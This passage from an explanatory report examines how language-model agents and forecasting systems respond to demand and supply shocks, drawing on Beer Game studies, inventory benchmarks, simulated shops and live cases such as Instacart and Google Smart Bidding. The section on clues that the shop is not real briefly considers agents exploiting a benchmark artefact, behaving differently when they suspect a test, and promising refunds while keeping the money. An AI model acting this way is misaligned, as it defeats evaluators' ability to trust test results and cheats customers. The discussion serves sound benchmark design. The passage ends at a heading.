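When Long and colleagues ran the same agents through the same game 30 times, the orders came out differently each time. They call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip ratio measures how much orders vary from week to week within a run. Agent bullwhip concerns how much one order varies between runs. If qₖ,ₜ is the order that stage k places in week t, the quantity of interest is

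σ²ₖ,ₜ = the variance of qₖ,ₜ across runs with identical demand.

Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one stage to the next stage up, or from one week to the next. Across the 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely, especially in later weeks.

The researchers then removed the shock and fixed customer demand at four cases a week. The orders still spread out, again mostly upstream and late in the game. A huge factory order in a shocked run may therefore not be caused by the shock.

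A simplified mathematical model explains how small errors could grow. Suppose each agent aims for a stock target but misses it by a random error with variance σ². The error raises one order and lowers the next by the same amount, which adds 2σ² to the variance of that agent's orders. The next agent up treats those orders as demand, and its forecasting multiplies their variance by at least Γ. If every agent has the same settings, then at stage k

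variance of orders ≥ 2σ²(1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Here λ is the weight the forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of demand the stock target covers. With λ = 0.1 and θ = 4, Γ is about 2. If each agent's target is typically off by one case, the retailer's orders vary by about 1.4 cases and the factory's by at least 5.4. The model assumes that orders can be negative, and language models may not order this way.

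### Voting, budgets and further training

If the differences came from randomness in the language model's answers, asking the model many times and taking the most common answer should reduce them. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, but the runs still differed about as much, and taking the median gave similar results. They attribute the differences to the underlying policy, because the agents over-react to backlogs or ignore beer on order.

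That can't be the whole explanation, since a bad policy applied consistently would produce the same bad orders in every run. The result also fits poorly with the simplified model. If a model's answers follow a bell curve, the median of 100 answers varies about an eighth as much as a single answer, so the spread at every stage should shrink to about an eighth. Perhaps the agents respond very differently to nearly identical situations, so that one case more or less in stock can change the median order from small to very large.

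In the 25-week game, capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand worked better. It lowered the average cost of Qwen-3 4B by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. But a real shop doesn't know total demand in advance, so it couldn't set the cap this way. If the kettle shop set its budget at twice last year's sales and demand then tripled, the limit would stop the agent from ordering enough kettles.

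Further training produced the largest improvement. The model played groups of simulated games, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, strengthened decisions that led to lower costs than the group average. Weekly demand in these games varied randomly around a constant level, so the model learned to handle the step in demand without training on one. The table gives costs over 25 weeks, with 30 runs for each set-up. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

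| Agents | Mean cost | Highest cost | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The best of the student teams that played for 25 weeks spent $1,582.50, almost exactly the untrained Qwen model's average. Even in its worst run, the trained model spent less than that team, though 30 runs are too few to rule out rare disasters. Long and colleagues also count it as a success that no order from the trained agents reached 100 cases, but customers in the game buy eight a week, so an order of 90 would still be an extreme over-reaction.

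Training a separate model for each of the four roles, on that role's costs alone, made the results worse than no training. The researchers conclude that training needs cost information from the whole supply chain. Their successful version doesn't quite support this, because it also scored each order by the later costs of the agent that placed it. The main difference was that all four roles trained one shared model, so pooling their experience may have mattered more than knowing the total cost.

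### Older models and more uncertainty

AIM-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, includes a Beer Game too. It tested five older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B. All five amplified demand, and Gemini did so the most, with bullwhip ratios (calculated from standard deviations) of 19.2 and 28.6.

Gemini had been the best of the five models at the newsvendor problem, where its orders weren't biased towards average demand. GPT-4o made 0% to 8% of the correct adjustment away from the average, GPT-4.1 made about 60%, and DeepSeek-V3 adjusted in the wrong direction. Doing well on a single decision evidently doesn't predict doing well in a supply chain, where each agent's order affects the others.

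Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents information about their partners reduced the bullwhip effect. Qwen's two bullwhip ratios fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratios fell almost to zero, but the model had begun copying its partners' orders. Long and colleagues found that some of the same kind of information, data on stock and on beer in transit, helped little and often made the swings worse. The two studies used different models and gave agents different information, so the conflict between their results is unresolved.

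A further AIM-Bench task made both demand and delivery times random. Three of the five models responded to this uncertainty in quite different ways:

| Model | Average cost per period | Stock held, in periods of demand | Share of periods out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 332 | 2.4 | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 649 | 6.8 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 794 | 1.7 | 54% |

Qwen held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and ran out just as often. Much of its stock must therefore have arrived at the wrong time. DeepSeek held too little stock and was out more than half the time. Both results suggest how a model might err in a sudden shock, though neither comes from one. A model that already overstocks when deliveries are irregular has little room to order more when a supplier fails.

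### Real shifts and imaginary ones

InventoryBench, the benchmark introduced in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, covers a wider range of shocks for a single product. Its ten demand patterns are steady demand, a lasting rise, a lasting fall, a rising trend, a falling trend, a change in variability, seasonal swings, two successive changes, a temporary spike or dip, and demand that depends on the previous period. Each pattern has four versions, with two random demand paths each. The researchers tested every path with three cost ratios and three delivery settings, for 720 tests. Another 600 tests use the 2019 weekly sales of 200 H&M clothing products, bringing the total to 1,320.

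Orders arrive at once in the first delivery setting and after four periods in the second. In the third, each order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive. The synthetic tests last 50 periods, and sudden changes begin in period 16. The buyer starts with five past demand figures, all from before the change.

The researchers compared four buyers. The first is a standard ordering rule that averages all past demand, and the second is a language model working alone. In the third, the rule recommends an order and the model makes the final decision. In the fourth, the model forecasts demand and the rule calculates the order. The table gives the scores for Gemini 3 Flash on the same scale as before, where 1 means meeting all demand with no leftover stock. The last row covers the delivery setting with lost orders, which the other rows exclude.

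| Test | Rule alone | Model alone | Rule advises, model orders | Model forecasts, rule orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady demand | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Lasting rise | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.789 | 0.800 |
| Lasting fall | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.611 | 0.656 |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| Change in variability | 0.706 | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Temporary spike or dip | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
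| Lost orders | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |

The model's poor score on steady demand comes partly from mistaking random variation for shifts in demand. In one test, demand averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After three periods of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini classified the change as a "demand regime shift" and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, which Gemini then classified as a downward trend. Demand reaches 145 or more by chance about once in 28 periods, so an agent that reacts each time will average nearly two false alarms in a 50-period test.

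But false alarms explain only a small part of the gap. When Gemini made the forecasts and the rule turned them into orders, the score was 0.780, which is 0.022 below the rule alone. The score fell by another 0.127 when Gemini also chose the orders. Most of that loss occurred when deliveries took four periods. Gemini alone averaged 0.82 against the rule's 0.88 with immediate delivery, but 0.48 against 0.72 with the four-period delay. Like the forgetful player in the Beer Game, Gemini had trouble keeping track of goods in transit.

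The rule makes the opposite error and misses real shifts. If demand falls from 100 to 50 in period 16, the rule still forecasts about 69 in period 50, because it gives the 20 stored figures of around 100 the same weight as the new ones. Gemini detected such changes much sooner. In a test where average demand doubled to 200, it treated the first high figure, 273, as a possible outlier. After a second high figure, 170, it treated the change as real and raised its forecast to about 220, which is a sensible delay for a change of this size.

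Gemini alone did hardly better than the rule on lasting falls. Its forecasts helped only when combined with the rule's arithmetic, which raised the score from 0.567 to 0.656. A temporary spike or dip requires the buyer to notice two changes, one at the start and one ten periods later. On these patterns, the combination scored 0.668 and the rule alone scored 0.651, a difference too small to rely on because each pattern's score is an average of only 48 tests.

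Grok 4.1 Fast behaved much like Gemini on lasting falls, scoring 0.493 alone and 0.653 when it only made the forecasts and the rule placed the orders. GPT-5 Mini didn't follow this pattern, scoring 0.627 alone and 0.582 with the rule. All three are small, fast models, and larger ones may be better at the arithmetic.

The scoring also doesn't show how severe the worst over-reactions were. The researchers count any loss as zero, so a buyer that fills a warehouse with unsellable goods scores the same as one that breaks even. When storing an item for one period cost as much as missing a sale, and deliveries took four periods, Gemini alone scored zero on lasting falls and on temporary spikes and dips. It made essentially no profit in any of those tests, and the scores don't show how much it lost.

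### Orders that never arrive

Lost orders did the most damage to the rule because it counts them as still on the way and never replaces them. If the kettle shop's supplier loses one order in four, only three quarters of the kettles the rule orders arrive six days later, on average. Each evening the rule orders only as many kettles as the shop sold that day, so average sales and orders fall by a quarter every six days. After a month, the shop sells about 24 kettles a day, although 100 people a day want one.

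A language model can work out that a delivery is overdue and stop counting it as incoming stock. In one test with an H&M strap top, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 items as on the way. Gemini identified three orders as lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210.

The instructions had warned the model that orders might never arrive, so this was not quite a test of the unexpected. The score of 0.353 against 0.154 also does not come entirely from detecting losses, because Gemini tends to overstock whatever the costs, and a buyer with too much stock is less likely to run out when orders go missing. On the synthetic tests with lost orders, its advantage was largest when a missed sale cost 19 times as much as storage, averaging 0.65 against the rule's 0.14. When the two costs were equal, Gemini averaged about 0.04 and the rule 0.07. Comparing Gemini's orders with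 those from runs in which every delivery arrived would separate the effect of detecting losses from that of habitual overstocking.

Other models' scores also varied here. In the researchers' detailed results, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 0.35 on all the tests with lost orders, but GPT-5 Mini scored less than 0.18, barely above the rule.

People can catch some of a model's errors. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants ordered stock for three H&M products, one of which lost a quarter of its orders. Participants who received advice from both the rule and Gemini scored 0.534 on average, while Gemini with the rule's advice but no participant scored 0.482. In the later periods of the game with lost orders, participants consistently ordered more than Gemini recommended, because Gemini sometimes used the rule's count of goods in transit. Participants who could only send Gemini general guidance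 every four periods scored 0.464, so people seem to have helped more by changing individual orders than by setting a strategy.

InventoryBench reveals demand even during stock-outs, so it can't test whether a buyer mistakes low sales for low demand. The researchers also treated H&M's recorded sales as true demand, after removing products that went more than two weeks of the year without a sale.

### Stronger rivals and customers who remember

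InventoryBench compares its language models with a weak baseline, a rule that never discards old data. The researchers acknowledge that the rule could include a method for detecting sudden changes, such as the CUSUM alarm described earlier, but they left such methods out because no single one handles all ten patterns. Their results therefore show that a language model can improve on this rule, which is much easier to beat than the best available software.

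*gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026) compares a wider range of methods. Its open testing framework has 26 stress scenarios, which vary the shape of the supply chain, the pattern of demand, and whether customers wait or leave when stock runs out. The default network has raw-material suppliers, three factories, two distributors and a shop. One program controls all the orders, so poor coordination between agents can't affect the results as it does in the Beer Game.

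They also record what information each method can use. A "blind" method has only past demand, current stock and orders on the way, while an "informed" one may also use a description of how demand behaves. Neither is given future demand. This matters for shocks because a program given the odds of a surge can prepare for it, whereas a blind one has to infer it from sales.

An informed method called stochastic programming got the best results. It works through many possible futures and picks the orders that do best on average, and it needed far more computing time per decision than the trained policies. The best trained policy was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which had learned to place orders by trial and error. Barati and Hu trained each policy once and didn't retrain it for individual scenarios, so the scenarios test how well it performs in conditions it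 wasn't tuned for.

Policies trained to copy another method's decisions did well while demand was stable but got worse when it shifted. This is a known weakness of imitation, because a shock can leave a warehouse badly stocked, and a policy trained only on an expert's well-run warehouse has no examples of what to do then. Another learned policy, built around a map of the supply network, did very well on the default network but was less reliable when the stages formed a single line.

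The language model in this study could only adjust the settings of an ordering policy, within limits. Barati and Hu regard it as a diagnostic tool rather than a controller fit to run a supply chain. In InventoryBench, a similar arrangement was among the best options, but the alternatives there were a simple rule and the model on its own.

In some scenarios, customers also remember bad service. Goodwill falls by 10% in each period with a stock-out, recovers by only 1% in each period without one, and never drops below a fifth of its normal level. Suppose the kettle shop's customers behaved this way and demand moved in proportion to goodwill. Three days without kettles would reduce demand to 73 a day, and recovery would take 32 days without a stock-out. The best first order after the stock-out would be about 130 kettles instead of 159.

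## What have simulated shops run by language models shown?

In an ordering test, an agent repeatedly makes one kind of decision. In a simulated shop, it runs the whole business, choosing suppliers, setting prices, buying stock and paying bills, while also dealing with events such as a storm or a faulty batch. This is closer to real trading, but it makes the effect of any one event harder to isolate.

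*RetailBench* puts an agent in charge of a supermarket for up to 180 days. Its developers took the products, prices and customer numbers from grocery records of the early 1990s and added simulated suppliers, reviews, returns and news. *E-Commerce Bench* gives an agent ¥100,000 and lets it run up to four online shops through a simulated 2026. The agent bargains with 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Alibaba's Qwen team led the work and makes four of the 18 models tested.

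### Staying in business

In the June version of *RetailBench*, each shop started with 30,000 in cash and paid 600 a day in rent. It compared seven models with a reference policy, a fixed set of rules with access to hidden information such as the true quality of each supplier's goods. The table gives each model's longest run.

| Shop run by | Days open | Final net worth | Products sold per day | Share of sales returned | Days with a stock-out |
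|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 180 | 131,510 | 34.5 | 2.0% | 122 |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 32.3 | 6.5% | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 32.6 | 8.6% | 116 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 | 25.7 | 12.3% | 62 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 | 12.1 | 10.8% | 52 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71 | 1,183 | 26.2 | 10.5% | 48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 | 4.0 | 13.5% | 14 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 | 6.7 | 10.3% | 24 |

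Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full term, and both finished with less than they started with. These results overstate how well the models typically did, because the developers picked each model's best run.

A shop needs no skill at trading to stay open for about two months. If it bought and sold nothing, it could pay the rent for 50 days. The reference policy's rules end a run after ten straight days of negative funds, and if the same limit applied to the models, the idle shop would last about 60 days. Four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days.

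At the top of the table, net worth exaggerates the gap between GPT-5.5 and the reference policy, because each shop that lasted 180 days paid 108,000 in rent. Before rent, GPT-5.5 made about 102,000 from trading, roughly half of the reference policy's 210,000 or so, but its final net worth was less than a fifth as large.

### Returns and empty shelves

The models had more returns than the reference policy largely because they bought worse goods. In *RetailBench*, each product has five suppliers, and customers return lower-quality goods more often. Across all model runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of order lines and the best one for 21.5%. Random choice would have picked the best one 20% of the time. Agents couldn't see quality directly, but they could look up suppliers' return rates and customers' ratings. The reference policy reads the quality score, so some of the difference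 in returns comes from its better information.

An average return rate doesn't show how an agent responds when returns jump. The March version of *RetailBench* includes an example plan that shows one such response. One soup had a return rate of about 25%. Reviewers mostly blamed one supplier, and the agent was now buying from another. It decided to watch the soup for three more days, which was sensible because customers could still be returning cans from the old supplier. But it also cut the price by 20% to stimulate demand, after an earlier price rise had reduced sales. If the problem persisted, the extra sales would lead to more returns.

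The same plan dealt with a shortage of tissues. The agent estimated that it would lose about 1,200 sales over three days, and that deliveries already on the way would then cover demand. It listed nothing to reorder, yet it ordered 800 more tissues that day. This might be an over-reaction, depending on how many tissues were already coming.

High prices can be profitable even when they lead to more returns. In *E-Commerce Bench*, charging 1.3 times a product's usual price raises its return rate by half, and returned goods go back into stock. GPT-5.6 Sol's high prices added 4.5 percentage points to its return rate and contributed to its refund bill of ¥1.62 million, the largest of any model, but it still earned the most. Qwen3.5-Plus's high prices added 5.9 points, and it finished last.

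Some returns should have surprised the agents. For 20 of the 60 product categories, the market description lists returns as low or very low, but the true rate can be 20% to 35%. Defective goods come back at least 40% of the time, three to seven days after shipping. Agents often dealt with dishonest suppliers more than once. Of 1,141 agreements with such suppliers, 943 were for a product that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice, counting the first deal.

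This is only partly neglect, because the simulator pools every supplier's stock of a product and doesn't show who supplied a returned item. An agent could find the supplier behind the returns by buying each product from one supplier at a time. Changing the shipping speed would also help, because fast delivery cuts returns by a quarter, though it doubles the freight cost. Yet in 72 of the 88 runs with any sales, the agent used a single speed for at least 98% of its shipments.

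The count of stock-out days is even less informative than the return rate. GPT-5.5 had 137 and the reference policy 122, but a day counts if even one product ran short. If each of 34 products ran out independently on 3% of days, the shop would have a stock-out on about 64% of days, close to the reference policy's 68%. Some stock-outs are also worth accepting. Under the newsvendor rule, the kettle shop should run out on about 8% of days. A shop with 34 such products would have at least one stock-out on 94% of days even if it ordered perfectly.

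DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fewer stock-out days than the reference policy but made far less money. GLM-5.1 had only 14 stock-out days, but it sold about four different products a day. The value of the sales each shop missed would be a better measure than stock-out days.

### Did the agents check before they acted?

*RetailBench* also measured whether agents looked at the evidence before acting. Before placing an order, an agent should have checked its stock, recent sales, suppliers' prices and some sign of their quality on the same day. Before changing a price, it should have checked the current price, the cost, the stock and recent sales. "Query depth" is the average share of these checks that the agent made, and "evidence completeness" is the share of actions for which it made all of them.

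GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 for depth and 0.97 for completeness. Grok-4.3 scored zero for completeness, but that may overstate how little it checked. An agent that checked everything except supplier quality before every order would score 0.75 for depth and zero for completeness. The same-day rule also penalises an agent that checked quality the day before and wrote itself a note.

Checking doesn't guarantee a good decision. Kimi-K2.6 had a query depth of 0.91, and its shop still closed after 130 days. Neither list of checks includes the news, so an agent could get a perfect score without reading about an event that would soon change its sales.

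Another measure rewards visible activity by counting how often the agent follows an action on a product with another order or price update within seven days. The reference policy scored 99%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 73% and GPT-5.5 44%. But the reference policy sends a price update for each of its products every day, even if the price stays the same, so it scores high automatically. GPT-5.5 acted less often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but ended with more than twice the net worth.

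A more useful measure is how often an agent ignored a problem completely. GPT-5.5 left 0.4% of stock-outs, returns and expired goods without any check or action in the following week, the same as the reference policy, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 0.3%. These two agents rarely overlooked a problem, but a check counts as a response even if the agent then did the wrong thing.

### Running out of cash

Agents in *E-Commerce Bench* pay for stock immediately but wait for their revenue. The platform holds the money for nine days after an order ships, then moves it to an online wallet, and the agent has to withdraw it to the bank account used for paying bills. In one example, an agent bought 40 accessories for ¥2,447 and received the first cash from them on day 16. The run ends if the bank account is overdrawn for ten days in a row.

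Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. In one, the agent received a warning on 3 January that its balance no longer covered a day's running costs. Four shops cost at most ¥520 a day to run, so the agent had spent more than ¥99,000 in three days. The first disaster in the simulated calendar, a winter storm, didn't begin until 15 January, so the agent had caused its own cash shortage.

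Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, which the developers attribute to stock that agents bought and never sold. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops in January, couldn't sell the goods and went bankrupt in May.

The clearest case of neglect in either simulator also involves cash. Agents started 177 days with an overdrawn bank account, and on 66 of those days the wallet held enough to cover the shortfall. Withdrawing the money would have taken ten simulated minutes. The simulator warned agents about low balances but didn't tell them how many days in a row they had been overdrawn.

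Models that were careful with cash tended to earn less. Three models never let their bank balance fall below ¥15,000, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners kept the smallest average balances of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. A sudden delay in payments might have bankrupted those two, but none occurred in the simulated year.

### Storms, shutdowns and sales

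The calendar in *E-Commerce Bench* has ten disasters or market shocks and eight promotions. Agents learn about a shock on the day it starts, but they usually hear about a promotion up to a week ahead and can choose whether to join. The table lists four of the shocks.

| Event | Dates | Effect on customers | Effect on new orders from suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storm | 15–18 January | Food sales double and fashion sales fall to 30% of normal | Deliveries take 2.5 times as long |
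| Logistics hub shutdown | 20–24 May | None | Deliveries take five times as long |
| Celebrity product recall | 20–24 August | Beauty sales fall to 40% of normal and fashion sales to 60% | None |
| Raw material shortage | 20–26 November | None | Deliveries take three times as long for three types of shop |

During the logistics shutdown, it is usually best to stop ordering, because the simulator fixes the delivery date when the agent places the order. If a supplier normally takes three days, an order on 20 May would take 15 days and arrive on 4 June, but an order on 25 May would arrive on 28 May. An agent that rushed to place emergency orders on 20 May would therefore get its goods a week later than one that waited until 25 May. Waiting wouldn't necessarily work for a real shop, because a real shutdown would also delay goods already on the road, whereas the simulator delivers those on time.

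Leaving prices alone can also be right. Nine of the 18 models changed their prices fewer than three times a year on average, which the developers present as a weakness because demand kept changing. But a shock in this simulator multiplies demand by the same factor at every price, so the most profitable price stays about the same, as it did when the kettle shop's traffic dropped. It changes somewhat when demand nears the limit of what a shop can sell, or when the agent joins a promotion, which makes customers more sensitive to price.

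The raw material shortage event includes a cost increase, but the developers found that the simulator never applies it, which makes that part of the event an accidental false alarm. An agent that bought extra stock to avoid higher prices would have paid to store it unnecessarily. The delivery delays were real, however, so a larger order just before or after the event would not prove that the agent was responding to the false cost increase.

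Models that joined more promotions ended the year richer. The developers conclude from this that neglect of events doesn't explain poor results, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. If anything, it suggests that neglecting promotions goes with lower earnings, though successful shops may simply have had more stock to put on sale. The evidence also doesn't cover storms or shutdowns, which agents can't choose to join.

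*RetailBench* has a different problem, because some event is always affecting its shop. It produces 20 news items a day, of which about two (10%) have an effect, and several events may be changing sales or costs at once. The reference policy's specified response to news is to multiply expected sales by the event's true effect, within limits of half and double, and order accordingly. A tester could compare a model's orders with this response after a particular event, but none of the published measures does so.

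### Why the final balance can't measure a response

A shock that lasts a few days barely affects a year's profit. The winter storm cuts fashion sales by 70% for four days, so a fashion shop loses 2.8 days' sales, or 0.8% of the year's total if trade is otherwise steady. GPT-5.6 Sol's five final balances in *E-Commerce Bench* had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean. Detecting a 0.8% effect against that much variation would take about 12,000 pairs of simulated years, by the rule of thumb given earlier for the number of repeats.

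A mean balance can also hide bankruptcies. GPT-5.5 came third with an average of ¥702,000, although two of its five runs went bankrupt. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million.

None of these tests compares runs with and without a given event. Every model in *E-Commerce Bench* went through the same ten shocks on the same dates. A model may have handled the storm badly and still ended the year rich because it bargained well with suppliers for the other 361 days.

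The March version of *RetailBench* comes closest to a fair comparison. It had three levels of difficulty. The middle and hard levels had the same 20 product categories, opening cash of 50,000 and rent of 1,000 a day, but only the hard level had news events and suppliers whose prices and quality changed over time. Seven models ran each level three times.

| Average over seven models | Without news or supplier changes | With both |
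|---|---|---|
| Days open | 46.5 | 45.5 |
| Share of sales returned | 14.0% | 17.9% |
| Share of goods that expired | 4.9% | 9.6% |

The developers suggest that news made little difference to survival because its effects take time to appear. But at both levels, the average model failed sooner than an idle shop would have. An idle shop could pay the rent for 50 days, and the March rules closed a shop after five days of unpaid rent, so it would have lasted about 55 days. Three of the seven models lasted longer with the news and supplier changes than without them.

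Returns and expired goods rose, while the reference policy's return rate stayed at 0.7%. Supplier changes are a likely cause of the extra returns, since customers return poor-quality goods more often. But the developers added the news and the supplier changes together, so the results can't separate their effects or show how a model responded to any single event.

### Clues that the shop isn't real

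An agent may do well in a simulator by noticing how the simulator works. *E-Commerce Bench* gives its promotions invented names, because a model that recognised China's largest shopping festival could set prices from memory. It also reports a clue left in by mistake. Each supplier's email address ends in an identifying number, and the honest suppliers in every category have the lower numbers. An agent that spotted this could have avoided fraud without reading any messages. The models probably didn't use the clue when choosing whom to contact, since they approached fraudulent suppliers about as often as would be expected from the supplier list.

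A model might also conclude that the shop is a test. The calendar in *RetailBench* starts in September 1991, which is an obvious hint. An agent that believes its customers aren't real might take risks it would otherwise avoid, or behave better than usual because it expects someone to check. In either case, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to what it would do in a real shop.

Both simulators deduct refunds automatically, so an agent can't promise a customer a refund and then keep the money. To test for this misconduct, a simulator would have to make paying a refund a separate action, so that a tester could compare the agent's promises with the payments in the shop's records.

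The end of the simulated year also distorts behaviour. The final score in *E-Commerce Bench* counts cash and money owed by the platform, but not unsold stock. A cold wave from 20 to 24 December multiplies home-goods sales by 2.5 and doubles delivery times. A real shop might restock for January, but an agent trying to raise its score should sell what it has and buy very little. A tester would be wrong to classify those small orders as neglect. *RetailBench* partly avoids this distortion by including stock in a shop's net worth.

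### Building a paired version

*E-Commerce Bench* already has most of what a paired test needs. A fixed formula determines sales, and its few random numbers depend on the product and the date, so two runs with identical actions end with exactly the same money. A tester could save a run on the evening before the logistics shutdown, including the agent's message history and notes, and continue it from copies. All the copies would start with the same stock, cash and suppliers, whatever mistakes the agent had made earlier in the year.

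Agents can respond to the news of a shutdown or to the late deliveries themselves, so the test should vary the two separately:

| | Deliveries normal | Deliveries slow |
|---|---|---|
| No news | Ordinary run | Silent shock |
| News of a shutdown | False alarm | Announced shock |

Comparing the false alarm with the ordinary run would show how much the news alone changes the agent's orders. The silent shock would show whether the agent detects late deliveries. Running each version 30 times, for 30 days each time, would take 3,600 simulated days for one model and one event. That is about ten years, or twice as long as each model ran in the original study.

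Some randomness would remain, because a language model writes the suppliers' messages and their wording varies, even though fixed rules decide the prices. Suppliers' advertised delivery times can also change between runs, so a tester would need to hold them constant. Suppliers go out of business after filling between 10 and 20 orders, so an agent that buys often loses them sooner. To compare responses to a supplier failure, the tester should therefore remove the same supplier on the same date in every shocked copy. The copies should also come from several different saved shops, because a result from one overstocked shop may not apply to a shop that is nearly empty.

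Pairing runs would be harder in Vending-Bench 2, a year-long test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine. Language models play its suppliers, including the dishonest ones, so a supplier may quote a different price in the second run for reasons unrelated to the shock. *E-Commerce Bench*, which presents a competing test, adds that a persuasive agent could talk such a supplier into selling below its minimum price. But these suppliers can also behave in unscripted ways, which is useful for finding unexpected failures. A tester could keep that variety and run more pairs, or set prices by fixed rules and use the language model only for the conversation.

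The tester would still need a reference response. They could find one by trying different policies in saved copies, such as ordering at once in some and waiting until the shutdown ends in others, and comparing the profits. These policies must use only what the agent could have known on 20 May, so they cannot depend on the date when the hub reopens.

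## What happens when a live system is shocked, by accident or on purpose?

A tester can bankrupt a simulated shop as often as they like. When a live shop is shocked, customers pay the wrong prices, suppliers load real lorries, and the tester can't repeat the week without the shock. Live shocks are still worth studying because a simulator contains only the consequences its programmers thought of.

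### The spring of 2020

Instacart, an American grocery service, sends people to supermarkets to collect customers' orders. It doesn't control the stores' stock, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be there. In mid-March 2020, panic buyers emptied stores of toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, while the model still relied on data from several weeks of ordinary shopping. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%.

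Instacart's engineers trained the model on no more than the latest ten days of data, updated its predictions hourly instead of every three hours, and retuned its settings. By June the measure was back to about 85%. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from these changes, since the engineers made them together and panic buying may also have eased.

Predictions based on a shorter period of data adapt faster but are noisier, as with the kettle buyer's forecasts. Suppose people normally find a product on 90% of visits, and panic buying cuts this to 30%. Ten days later, the average over the last 28 days is still 69%, while the average over the last ten days is 30%.

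Instacart later added a faster remedy, because its models need many observations to adapt to an abrupt change. The app offers a product only if its predicted chance of being on the shelf is above a threshold, which engineers can now change without retraining the models. With a threshold of 60%, the app would offer the product above because of its outdated 69% prediction. Raising the threshold to 75% hides that product immediately, but also hides some products that really do have a 70% chance of being there. Engineers can set different thresholds for each retailer, place and type of product, so they can respond to a flood in one city without hiding groceries in another.

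The company also replaced the model with one that Instacart says has three parts. The first estimates how often people usually find an item, using 7 to 180 days of records, and the second estimates how far recent events have moved the item from that baseline. The third uses the latest report from the store. If someone has just found the shelf empty, it uses past restocking times to estimate when the item will be back. This lets the model react quickly while still using the long record, although Instacart gives no figures for how well it handles another shock as large as the one in March 2020.

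Kahn (2020), in *This is not a drill*, reports that visits to the website of Ocado, a British online grocer, reached four times any previous peak that month. The company's security software had learned what ordinary traffic looked like, so it classified the surge as a cyberattack and moved to block the visitors. Staff intervened in time. Blocking real customers would have reduced sales while demand was rising. A check on completed orders might have prevented the mistake, since attackers rarely complete purchases.

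### When an advertising platform stops receiving sales

Google's Smart Bidding sets a bid for each advertising auction, partly from the share of clicks that lead to a sale. The advertiser's website reports those sales, so if its conversion tag breaks, Smart Bidding bids too little.

Suppose the kettle shop wants £6 of sales for every £1 it spends on adverts. One click in fifty leads to a £30 sale, so a click brings in 60p on average and the software bids 10p. If the conversion tag then misses half the sales, a click appears to bring in 30p and the right bid appears to be 5p. Real bidding software combines new data with old, so its bids would fall more gradually.

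Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (January 2021) introduced a way for advertisers to mark dates with bad data, so that Smart Bidding ignores data from those dates.

The excluded dates should start before the fault does, because the exclusion applies to clicks and people often buy days after clicking. Google's *About data exclusions* gives the example of a fault from 15 to 18 October, where sales follow clicks by up to five days. Someone who clicked on 12 October and bought on the 16th would appear to have bought nothing, so the advertiser should exclude clicks from 10 to 18 October, nine days for a four-day fault. Some of those clicks have accurate records, but Google prefers to lose them rather than keep bad data, and recommends excluding at least 90% of the affected clicks.

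Even then, bids may drop for a while before the exclusion takes full effect. Google's *Use data exclusions for conversion data outages* suggests lowering the required return in the meantime. In the kettle example, halving the target from £6 to £3 would raise the bid from 5p back to 10p. The shop would have to restore the target promptly, because a £3 target produces a 20p bid once the software values a click at 60p again. When a fault affects a week or more of clicks, Google warns that performance may fluctuate for one or two conversion cycles (a cycle is the usual time between a click and a sale).

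Google also recommends excluding data from website outages. These data are correct, since the shop really did sell nothing, but like data from stock-out days they are a poor guide to what a click will be worth later. Advertisers should therefore consider whether data will help predict ordinary days, as well as whether they are correct, when deciding what to exclude.

Advertisers have a separate tool for real changes that they expect. An advertiser who plans a two-day sale can enter a 40% increase in conversion rate for those days in Smart Bidding. Google's *Create a seasonality adjustment* recommends such adjustments for events of one to seven days and warns that they may work less well for events longer than 14 days. Search Engine Land advised advertisers not to use them for the swings caused by COVID-19. Nobody could predict how large those swings would be or when they would end, so the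 software had to learn from the new data.

### Real shops run by agents

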